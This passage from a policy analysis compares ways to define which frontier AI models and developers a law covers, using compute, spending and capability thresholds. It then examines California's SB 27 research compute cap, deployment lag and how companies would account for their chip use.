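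Counting affiliates doesn't help with companies that are independent. The two laboratories in the last section that each used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same model would have spent about $83 million apiece on chip time, so both could be exempt under a $1 billion spending test.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability rule covers a model if evaluations (tests of what it can do) reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. In principle, this fits the risk better than any other criterion. For example, it could cover a small chemistry model such as MegaSyn and exempt an enormous driving model.

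In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, write such a definition with industry's help and keep it up to date. The aim is to keep the category small and focused on exceptional models. Maldonado cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

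Comparing models this way keeps the number of covered models down, but it can exempt a model that is still dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon today, it will still be able to in two years, when it is far behind the frontier. Comparison with the leading models makes sense in a law meant to identify new risks, but a law meant to prevent a known harm needs a fixed standard for the ability that causes it.

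The United States began building a capability test in June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then join a voluntary programme before release (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives August 1 as the deadline for the benchmark and its threshold. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also prevents them from working out in advance whether a model will be covered.

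That would matter more if coverage brought binding duties. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes the government for restricting exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 but treating OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although the two had similar capabilities, and for later lifting the restrictions without explaining why. Those restrictions were separate from the benchmark, but they show how hard it is for companies to plan when the government judges models by unpublished criteria.

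### Who has to test?

A pure capability rule would burden ordinary developers because they would have to test a model to learn that it is exempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a credible set of tests costs $100,000. The hospital spent only about $58 on its fine-tuning. The startup spent about $117,000 on chip time for its training run, so testing would nearly double its bill.

The results would also come too late for developers to take precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Even an honest test can miss a dangerous ability, because the result depends on how much time, computing power and skill the tester puts in. Developers who test least thoroughly would therefore be the most likely to be exempt.

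Making the tests compulsory, with a set procedure or an outside tester, would weaken developers' incentive to avoid finding out what their models can do. Requiring this of everybody would be unreasonable, so the usual proposal is to require tests only above a low compute floor. A floor of 10²⁴ FLOP would exempt students, hospitals and startups. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so $100,000 of testing would add about 7 per cent to the cost. With a floor of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would add about 0.7 per cent.

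The floor has some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but they are milder because the floor only determines who has to test. It would still miss MegaSyn. A lower floor for models trained mainly on biological or chemical data would help, though it would put some burden on small drug-discovery firms.

Legislators could also use capability tests to make exceptions to a simpler rule. The EU does this by letting providers contest the presumption of systemic risk, so only companies that can afford a $14 million training run need to produce evidence about capability. The Commission itself must justify designating a model below the threshold. ARI would start with a definition based on compute and spending and have the regulator move to one based on capability later, with CAISI's help. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable, with caution, to cover any developer whose system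 clearly shows highly dangerous abilities.

The company and capability approaches can therefore be combined. Spending on frontier research is a good basis for deciding which companies must report and test, because companies that spend heavily on it can afford to comply and know beforehand that the rules cover them. Test results are a better basis for restricting a particular model. The lean laboratory would still escape the reporting and testing requirements, so a regulator would need the power and staff to test such a laboratory's model itself.

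The table scores the three tests separately. For these scores, the company test uses spending on frontier research, and the capability test has no compute floor.

| Criterion | Training compute | Company | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Good. Developers can estimate it before training. | Good. The year's budget settles it. | Poor. Developers must train the model and then test it. |
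| Simple | Fair. It is one number, but laws differ on what to count. | Fair. Most firms are obviously exempt, but those near the line need careful accounting. | Poor. It needs agreed tests and pass marks, and frequent updates. |
| Checkable from outside | Fair. Chip use gives an estimate if a regulator can see it. | Fair. Auditors can check the books, but foreign firms may be out of reach. | Fair. Outsiders can repeat a published test if they have access to the model. |
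| Matched to risk | Fair to poor. It misses efficient models and small specialized ones. | Fair. It covers everything the leading companies do but misses lean laboratories. | Good, if the tests are thorough. |

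## Will a fixed line come to cover ordinary work as computing gets cheaper?

A compute threshold written into a statute stays fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that pace, the largest run in a little over three years would use a hundred times as much compute as a threshold set at the size of today's largest run.

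David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, raised this problem with a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October 17 post in which he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said on November 30 that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. He also argued that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

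The 10²⁷ figure can apply only to the largest runs, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap for those models is less than tenfold.

The argument about costs gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP halves every two years, a run that costs P₀ today will cost

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(−t/2)

after t years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so after six years it would cost an eighth of that, or $1.7 million. Suppose a law's duties cost $500,000 for each covered model. They would add less than 4 per cent to the price of the run today, but 29 per cent in six years.

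### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, would apply only to large companies. It would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP only if the developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both thresholds would be exempt however cheap training became.

It is less clear whether the draft has the same limit. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which implies that it includes the size test. Sacks evidently read the draft differently or thought the test too weak, because the October post said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable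 "if limited to true frontier companies". The wording may still change. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic promised lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

If the bill includes the size test, Sacks's prediction fails for startups but could come true for bigger companies. A business-software company with $600 million in AI-related revenue might not spend $14 million to train its own model today, but it might well spend $1.7 million in six years, and the bill would then cover it. More of software companies' revenue will also count as AI-related as they add AI to everything they sell. The $500 million threshold is fixed too, so more companies will cross it as the industry grows.

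Sacks's objection is stronger against rules that also cover small firms, such as the EU's systemic-risk duties and the lighter duties in California's AB 1.

How much it matters if a fixed line comes to cover ordinary work depends on the duties it triggers. Anthropic's draft would require independent evaluation, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that evaluators could certify themselves, and cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This would seriously weaken a safety law, but it would also make compliance fairly cheap for a small company.

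### How many models will cross the line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. The forecast starts from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it has over 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million.

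Kumar and Manning first project the total computing used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the yearly growth of training compute in the database from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4, from a separate forecast based on the supply of chips. The lower rate has three times the weight. They then assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

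The last step divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest used about 90 per cent of the total, and those trained with between a hundredth and a tenth as much used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues, and add randomly drawn models to each size band until its share of the compute is used up. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about the largest training run's share of the total.

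The table gives their median estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
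| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By the median estimates, about 48 models would cross 10²⁵ FLOP during 2028, up from 22 during 2025, so Sacks is right that the number is rising. But large developers release several models each. If the average were five, even the high estimate of 306 models would come from only about 60 companies worldwide, some of them in China, which is far short of most of Silicon Valley.

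The forecast may, though, undercount models from the kind of company Sacks has in mind. Kumar and Manning warn that their database is likely to miss models far below the frontier. In their median case, a few models exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would use about a thousandth of the leading models' compute. An ordinary company could train such a model without Epoch AI listing it.

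The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP shows how a fixed line can come to cover many more models. In 2020, only two models in the database were above it, one of them GPT-3, the largest of that year. There were 9 by the end of 2021, 29 by 2022 and 54 by 2023, and Epoch AI later identified at least 201. A training run at the threshold, once a frontier run, now costs about $140,000 in chip time.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell within their intervals. This support is limited because they had based their assumptions on data from the same years. Later counts are a better test. Epoch AI found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 in mid-April 2025. At that rate, there would be about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast. The forecast for 2026 is harder to check because developers now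 publish their training totals less often. Most of the 2026 Claude models are small, which suggests that the forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP may be a little high, but one company's models are weak evidence.

### What an ordinary budget will buy

A count of models doesn't tell a particular developer when it will cross the line. Suppose a developer's training budget stays the same, the price of computing halves every h years, and the threshold is R times its present run. It will reach the threshold after

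h × log₂(R) years.

The table applies this to the student, the hospital and the startup. The faster rate is the 1.65-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency that Kumar and Manning take from another forecast. Prices would fall that fast only if better chips cost no more than old ones.

| Job | How many times larger 10²⁵ FLOP is | Years to reach it if prices halve every two years | Years to reach it if prices fall 1.65-fold a year |
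|---|---|---|---|
| Student's week on a gaming card | 330,000 | 37 | 25 |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 240,000 | 36 | 25 |
| Startup's training run | 120 | 14 | 10 |
| The startup's run on ten times the budget | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A fixed line won't cover the student or the hospital for decades. It might cover the startup sooner, because successful startups' budgets grow. If the startup spent $1.2 million on chip time instead of $117,000, it could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by about 2033, and possibly two years earlier. Even on its present budget, it would cross the EU's lower threshold in about six months.

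These estimates suggest that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should spare ordinary work for a few years but would be a poor choice for a statute that nobody planned to revisit. If computing prices halve every two years, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would add about seven years before the better-funded startup could afford to reach it.

### Better algorithms pull the other way

Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper could keep ordinary work below it. This carries some risk, because better methods let a training run of a given size produce a more capable model with each new generation.

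Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or every 14 months at the slowest. Even at the slower rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when President Biden issued the 2023 order. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released in 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model at the threshold Sacks considers too low may therefore be stronger than any that existed when American officials first decided which models to watch.

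Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the same ability will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A threshold still at 10²⁵ would cover a model with that ability. If legislators had meanwhile raised the threshold to 10²⁶ to spare small firms, its developer would have no obligations under the rule.

Keeping the threshold unchanged only postpones this. After six years, the same ability would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and each FLOP would cost an eighth as much, so training would cost about $34,000 instead of $139 million. With the slower halving, it would cost about $500,000. These are long extrapolations, so the exact sums are unreliable. But a threshold low enough to cover the $34,000 model would also cover the startup.

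California's SB 1047 included an early attempt to account for better algorithms. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an earlier version of the bill also covered smaller models if their developers could expect them to match what models above 10²⁶ FLOP could do in 2024. The standard of performance would have stayed fixed while the compute needed to meet it fell, so such a test would eventually cover ordinary developers, and sooner than a fixed number of FLOP would. If matching the models of 2024 comes to cost $34,000, thousands of companies could do so by accident.

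No single threshold can therefore exempt startups and still cover dangerous models for long. Sacks worries mainly about companies that train harmless models, and a higher threshold would help them. Someone who worries about weapons would want the threshold to stay the same or fall. Both can accept the same facts about computing and still disagree about whether it is worse to regulate a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one.

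### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold covers any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run covers a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. That number is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

The reason for the steadiness is simple arithmetic. Let T be all the compute spent on training released models in a year, and s the share that goes to the largest run, which is then s × T. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90 per cent of T. If the average one is 40 per cent as large as the largest, a figure chosen here for illustration, their number is

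n ≈ (0.9 × T) / (0.4 × s × T) = 0.9 / (0.4 × s)

T cancels out, so cheaper computing does not change n. With s at 16 per cent, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning assume, n is about 14. If many more companies train very large models and s falls to 5 per cent, n rises to 45. The count therefore stays steady only if the industry remains about as concentrated as Kumar and Manning expect.

A relative threshold would almost completely answer Sacks's objection, but it can exempt important models. If the largest training run now uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10²⁶ FLOP and would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models, even though some were at the frontier. A threshold at about a thirtieth of the largest run, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, might cover more of them. Kumar and Manning expect that threshold to cover 20 to 24 models a year.

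Under a relative threshold, one company's decision could also change its rivals' legal duties. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If a laboratory trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and its rivals' next models might fall outside the law without being any safer. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between relative and fixed thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier.

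Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which may be a competitor's secret. In one version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator takes the largest existing model as the benchmark for the next three months. The regulator could publish the resulting threshold without naming the model. Since a large run can last two to four months, the law should apply the threshold in force when training starts.

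### Who should update the threshold?

California has chosen a yearly review. Under section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, the Department of Technology must consider whether the law still defines frontier models and their developers, both large and small, in the right way, and recommend any changes. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025) gives the considerations that the department has to weigh. Three of them concern how well a definition works in practice:

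- whether people can determine before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how complicated it is to determine this
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The department must also consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, as well as thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should align with a federal definition where doing so is consistent with the law's purposes.

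The review is meant to ensure that the definitions cover models and developers "at the frontier" and that the heavier duties fall on well-resourced developers. The stated criteria don't include how dangerous a model is, although the department could consider that under the law's wider purposes. If the department takes the wording literally, it will have reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances, even if older abilities remain dangerous. For now, the 2026 Claude models give it a reason to recommend a lower threshold.

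The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register, showed no report filed as of August. The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold, but Ansari notes that it provides no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

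Legislators could also give a threshold an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless they renewed it. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses an expiry date for a different purpose. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the bill's override of state laws would end after three years unless Congress reauthorized it. An expiry date forces a decision, but if Congress can't agree on the threshold, the whole rule may lapse. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the old threshold in force until Congress chose a new one, though that would remove most of the pressure to choose.

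| Method | Can developers know in advance? | Is it simple to apply and check? | What happens if officials do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in statute | Yes, unless legislators amend it | Yes | The threshold falls further behind the frontier |
| Yearly review, as in California | Yes, unless legislators act on the advice | Yes | The same, but legislators have a report in front of them |
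| Delegated power, as in the EU | Yes, if the agency gives notice | Yes | The threshold falls further behind the frontier |
| Relative threshold | Only if a regulator publishes the figure | Less so, because it depends on a rival's run | In principle, it moves with the largest run |
| Expiry date | Yes, until the date approaches | Yes | The rule lapses, or the old threshold continues |

### Should an agency have the power to move it?

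Letting an agency change the threshold is the fastest way to correct a bad one, but developers can reasonably object that the agency might change it after they have made their plans. Suppose a startup plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵, and the agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ while the model is training. The startup now has duties that it didn't budget for. Even if the agency never does this, investors may worry that it will. In California, objections to SB 53 led legislators to remove the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's definitions (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

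In its comments on the draft California report, LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) responded to concerns about updating by recommending that legislators state the law's purpose, require periodic reviews, and choose a body with enough information and expertise to update the rules. A clear purpose would limit what the agency could do, and regular reviews would let developers know when the rules might change. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it also said that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI develops. Anthropic's own federal draft allows less updating on some important points. Hashim calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override much of state law, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

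A threshold set in statute isn't very certain either. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, AB 1 proposes to cut California's threshold tenfold, and New York rewrote its law before it started to apply. An agency with narrow powers could be more predictable. The statute could require a year's notice before the agency lowers the threshold, limit each cut to a factor of three, and exempt training runs already under way. The startup in the example could then finish its model without new duties. Raising the threshold needs no notice because it burdens no developer, but the agency should first test some of the models it is about to exempt.

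## How can a rule separate frontier research from other work inside one company?

Thresholds for compute, revenue or spending determine which companies and models a rule covers. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, also separates frontier research from everything else within each covered company.

### What SB 27 would restrict

Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. It applies to any "very large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past twelve months. According to Lifland and colleagues, that spending includes computing and staff pay. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker expects the bill to reach the five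 fastest-moving laboratories, though he didn't name them. The hypothetical new laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on frontier research and has almost no customers would also meet the test.

The bill would introduce two limits on April 1, 2027, but doesn't yet give a figure for either. The research compute cap limits the share of its computing that a developer may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The deployment lag is a waiting period that starts at the developer's last change to a frontier model's parameters. During the lag, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

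Suppose a rule makes a company wait six months before its own researchers can use a new model. If the company finishes a model on May 1, customers can use it that day, and the company's researchers can use it from November 1. If the company retrains the model in August to correct mistakes about drug doses, the wait starts again for the corrected version, though the company could presumably keep an unchanged copy for its researchers to use in November. Researchers at other firms could use the model from May because they are customers.

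The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would matter more later, if AI systems come to do most of the research themselves. AI Futures Project, which also published Lifland and colleagues' analysis, argues in its August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, that this should make a lag easier to accept. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect a lag to change little.

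The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, the office could also slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of Becker's press release, adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among research and development, serving customers, and reducing risks.

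### Accounting for the chips

A cap on research's share of computing requires a way to measure that share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed one a few weeks before Becker introduced the bill.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the type and number of chip-hours, the time, and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference jobs, it includes the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has a contract under which the company stores nothing.

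Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. In one sample entry, a training job used 96,000 hours on GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip. If the company counts each GB200 as 2.5 H100s, an illustrative ratio, the job used 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

If a rule caps the share of a company's computing that goes to research, the way computing is measured can decide whether the company complies. Suppose the cap is 20 per cent, and a company uses 100,000 old chips for research and 100,000 new ones to serve customers. Measured in chip-hours, research takes 50 per cent of the computing. Measured in 16-bit operations, it takes 33 per cent if a new chip does twice as many as an old one. Measured in operations in the fastest format each chip supports, it takes 17 per cent if a new chip does five times as many. The company would comply only under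 the last measure.

Lifland and colleagues object that SB 27, which counts operations, lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with many types of chip can pick the most favourable method and move its research onto the chips that the method undervalues, which a rival with only one type of chip can't do. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least notice an odd choice. A single official list of ratios would be fairer, though companies could still move jobs between chips to exploit its errors.

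The company classifies its jobs as capabilities work or other work. AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, and any internal use of AI that helps with these.

The company also has to estimate its idle computing, which includes spare chips, chips down for repairs, and new racks it hasn't started using. Unless a rule deals with idle chips separately, a company could lower its research share by buying chips and leaving them switched off.

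Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the resulting shares, its methods and its likely error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from its non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor checks the disclosure, which should list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, then moving it as soon as possible to a document that carries real legal liability, such as the company's financial disclosures.

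### What the shares look like

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, one for a company under no limit and one for a company that has moved computing away from capabilities research. In the first, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the company's computing. Another 2 per cent goes to answering customers whose conversations the company later uses for training, which also counts as capabilities work. Answering other customers takes 19 per cent, classifiers that detect misuse take 4 per cent, and non-capabilities research takes 4 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is idle.

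The table applies the two examples to a company with computing equal to one million H100s.

| Use of computing | No limit | Research limited |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% (660,000 chips) | 20% (200,000 chips) |
| Serving customers | 19% (190,000 chips) | 51% (510,000 chips) |
| Everything else, including idle chips | 15% (150,000 chips) | 29% (290,000 chips) |

Capabilities work loses 460,000 chips, and customers get 320,000 of them. A threshold on individual training runs could not move that many chips. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final training runs use only about 10 per cent of a developer's research computing. In the first example that would be 66,000 chips, and the other 594,000 would generate data and run experiments and research agents.

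### Four jobs that are hard to classify

Suppose a safety team trains a model to admit when it is unsure instead of inventing an answer, and the model also gets better at scientific problems. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work regardless of the team's intentions, because their category includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

A company might write a filter to remove instructions for growing pathogens from its training data. If the filter also removes spam and duplicates, the next model learns more from each computing operation. Filtering is on the list of capabilities work, but a filter that removed only the dangerous text would presumably count as safety work. An auditor would have to know how the filter affects the finished model, which might not be clear from the code alone.

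Answering a customer counts as serving customers unless the company uses the conversation for training, directly or in paraphrase. The company may not know at the time whether it will. If it answers a question in March and selects the conversation for training in June, it will already have published several disclosures that put the job in the wrong category, and it has to correct them or add the computing to June's total. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by forbidding developers subject to a limit from training on any customer data, but that would also remove a common way of finding and fixing a product's mistakes.

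**A shared coding agent.** Product engineers and researchers use the same AI agent to write code. Its log records who started each session and which research jobs the agent launched, which is usually enough to separate capabilities work, such as speeding up a training run, from other work, such as repairing the billing page. But an engineer might reduce the compute the model needs, which helps customers and also lets the company run more research agents on the same chips. Dean and Larsen's definition counts this as capabilities work, even if the product team asked for it.

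Suppose the agent uses 50,000 of the million chips, 20,000 of them for research. Counting only the research sessions adds 2 percentage points to the capabilities share, and counting all sessions adds 5. The 3-point difference hardly matters to a company whose share is 66 per cent, but under a 20 per cent cap it is 15 per cent of the company's allowance.

If this agent runs on the company's newest model, the researchers clearly can't use it until SB 27's lag ends. It's less clear whether the billing team can, because billing is neither frontier research nor one of the four permitted uses. Lifland and colleagues think the bill's definition of the lag is good but may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

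### Does the definition have to be exact?

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact definition matters little, as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities computing in ways that greatly advance capabilities. A few misclassified experiments would not undermine a limit that cuts research from 66 to 20 per cent.

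The random sample of projects helps with this. A project's chance of selection is proportional to its computing. If a fraction f of the supposedly non-capabilities computing is really capabilities work, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least one such project is

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

The chance that the first disclosure reveals an error is 96 per cent at f = 10 per cent and 45 per cent at f = 2 per cent, so large errors would probably turn up immediately, while small ones might last for months. This assumes that a reader can recognize capabilities work from a short description, which is doubtful for something like the data filter.

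The argument is convincing for a large cut in research but weaker for small adjustments. Companies may also misreport deliberately, and Dean and Larsen think their basic method needs much stronger auditing to withstand that. They believe such auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reports 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than the cap allows. That is still far below 66 per cent, but if the Office of Emergency Services lowered the cap from 20 to 18 per cent at a quarterly review, nobody could be sure that companies had complied.

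Lifland and colleagues report that under SB 27, independent verification of developers' reports would start only on October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Focal News reports that the cost of the evaluators is still undecided.

### Research with smaller models

Both of SB 27's limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company could do its research with smaller models instead. They think a newly trained model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Their other main objection to the bill is that it may slow research too little and too late.

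The evidence is mixed on whether a company could avoid a lag by building a strong research assistant below the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a new model of 10²⁵ FLOP matches a six-month-old model of only about 1.7 × 10²⁵, so a company whose older model took 10²⁶ FLOP would gain nothing by switching. But some models have done much better than that rate. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training after the main run. These methods make it easier to build a strong research assistant below the threshold, and a lag would give companies a new reason to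 try.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it from the two limits would not affect the student, the hospital or the startup, because none of them spends $1 billion a year on frontier research. But it could bring more of a large company's ordinary work, such as a small language model that sorts email, under the cap. Legislators could reduce this problem by keeping an exemption for small models that the company doesn't use to develop larger ones.

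The same threshold affects which companies are covered, because only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. If the new laboratory spent $600 million of its $1.5 billion research budget on smaller models, only $900 million would count and neither limit would apply to it. Dropping the threshold from the spending test would be riskier for other companies, because the test would then depend entirely on how the law worded its definition of frontier research. A software company with a large AI budget might not know whether it was covered.

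Research could also move to other companies. Startups could use the newest models for AI research with no lag, and their computing would not count toward the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would return to the large developers. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that developers under a limit agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. This would block one way for results to return, but small firms that depend on selling such data would lose their biggest customers.

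### Should the cap be a share?

According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about using fractional compute caps. There are some good reasons to share this worry.

If a company has total computing T and the cap is a fraction c, the company can use at most c × T for research. At 20 per cent, it needs four chips doing other work for every research chip. The company can therefore do more research by growing. If the million-chip company expanded to 3.3 million chips, it could use 660,000 for research, as many as it used for capabilities work before the cap.

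A cap on the fraction of computing used for research also treats similar research programmes differently. An established laboratory with a billion users already has many chips serving them, while a new laboratory has almost no customers and uses nearly all its computing for research. Under a 20 per cent cap, the new laboratory would have to find customers quickly or leave most of its chips idle, assuming that idle chips count in the total. Mowshowitz answers the charge of regulatory capture, that big companies favour rules that hurt their smaller rivals, by pointing out that these restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories and put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for companies below the $1 billion threshold, but it doesn't help a new laboratory just above it.

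felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the total amount of computing that a company may use for research, with a progressive tax on research computing below it. This would avoid both problems, because neither the number of customers nor the number of idle chips would matter. It would still require someone to separate research from other work, and errors in converting between chips would matter just as much. A fixed amount might also suit companies of different sizes badly, and regulators would have to revise it as algorithms improved.

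The AI Futures Project favours limits on computing shares as an early step, but thinks a constant percentage would delay progress mostly while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when the risks are greater and models can help more with safety research. SB 27 partly addresses this by adding a lag, which has more effect as models do more of the research, and by letting the state adjust both limits.

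Either kind of limit can also create an overhang, felipecalerof's term for progress that builds up during a slowdown and arrives quickly when the slowdown ends. In the table's example, the company could move the 460,000 reassigned chips back to research soon after the state lifted the cap, and by then it would have better algorithms to run on them.

### Safety research and product improvements

A broad definition of capabilities work makes a cap harder to evade, but it also forces some safety research to compete for the same limited computing. The team that taught its model to admit uncertainty would be using part of the company's 20 per cent, which a manager might prefer to use for a larger model. But if the company could exempt the experiment from the cap by labelling it safety work, it would have a reason to label as much of its other work as it could the same way.

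The AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid the need to judge each experiment. A developer would use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, and it would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from that research. A company that used the safety share to advance capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

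Publication might discourage safety researchers from testing the company's most advanced methods, because competitors would see them, and that would make the research less useful. The group therefore recommends starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent, letting researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details, and raising the minimum only if the arrangement works. It expects some leakage even then. Its forecast assumes that using 25 per cent of computing for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent for capabilities directly.

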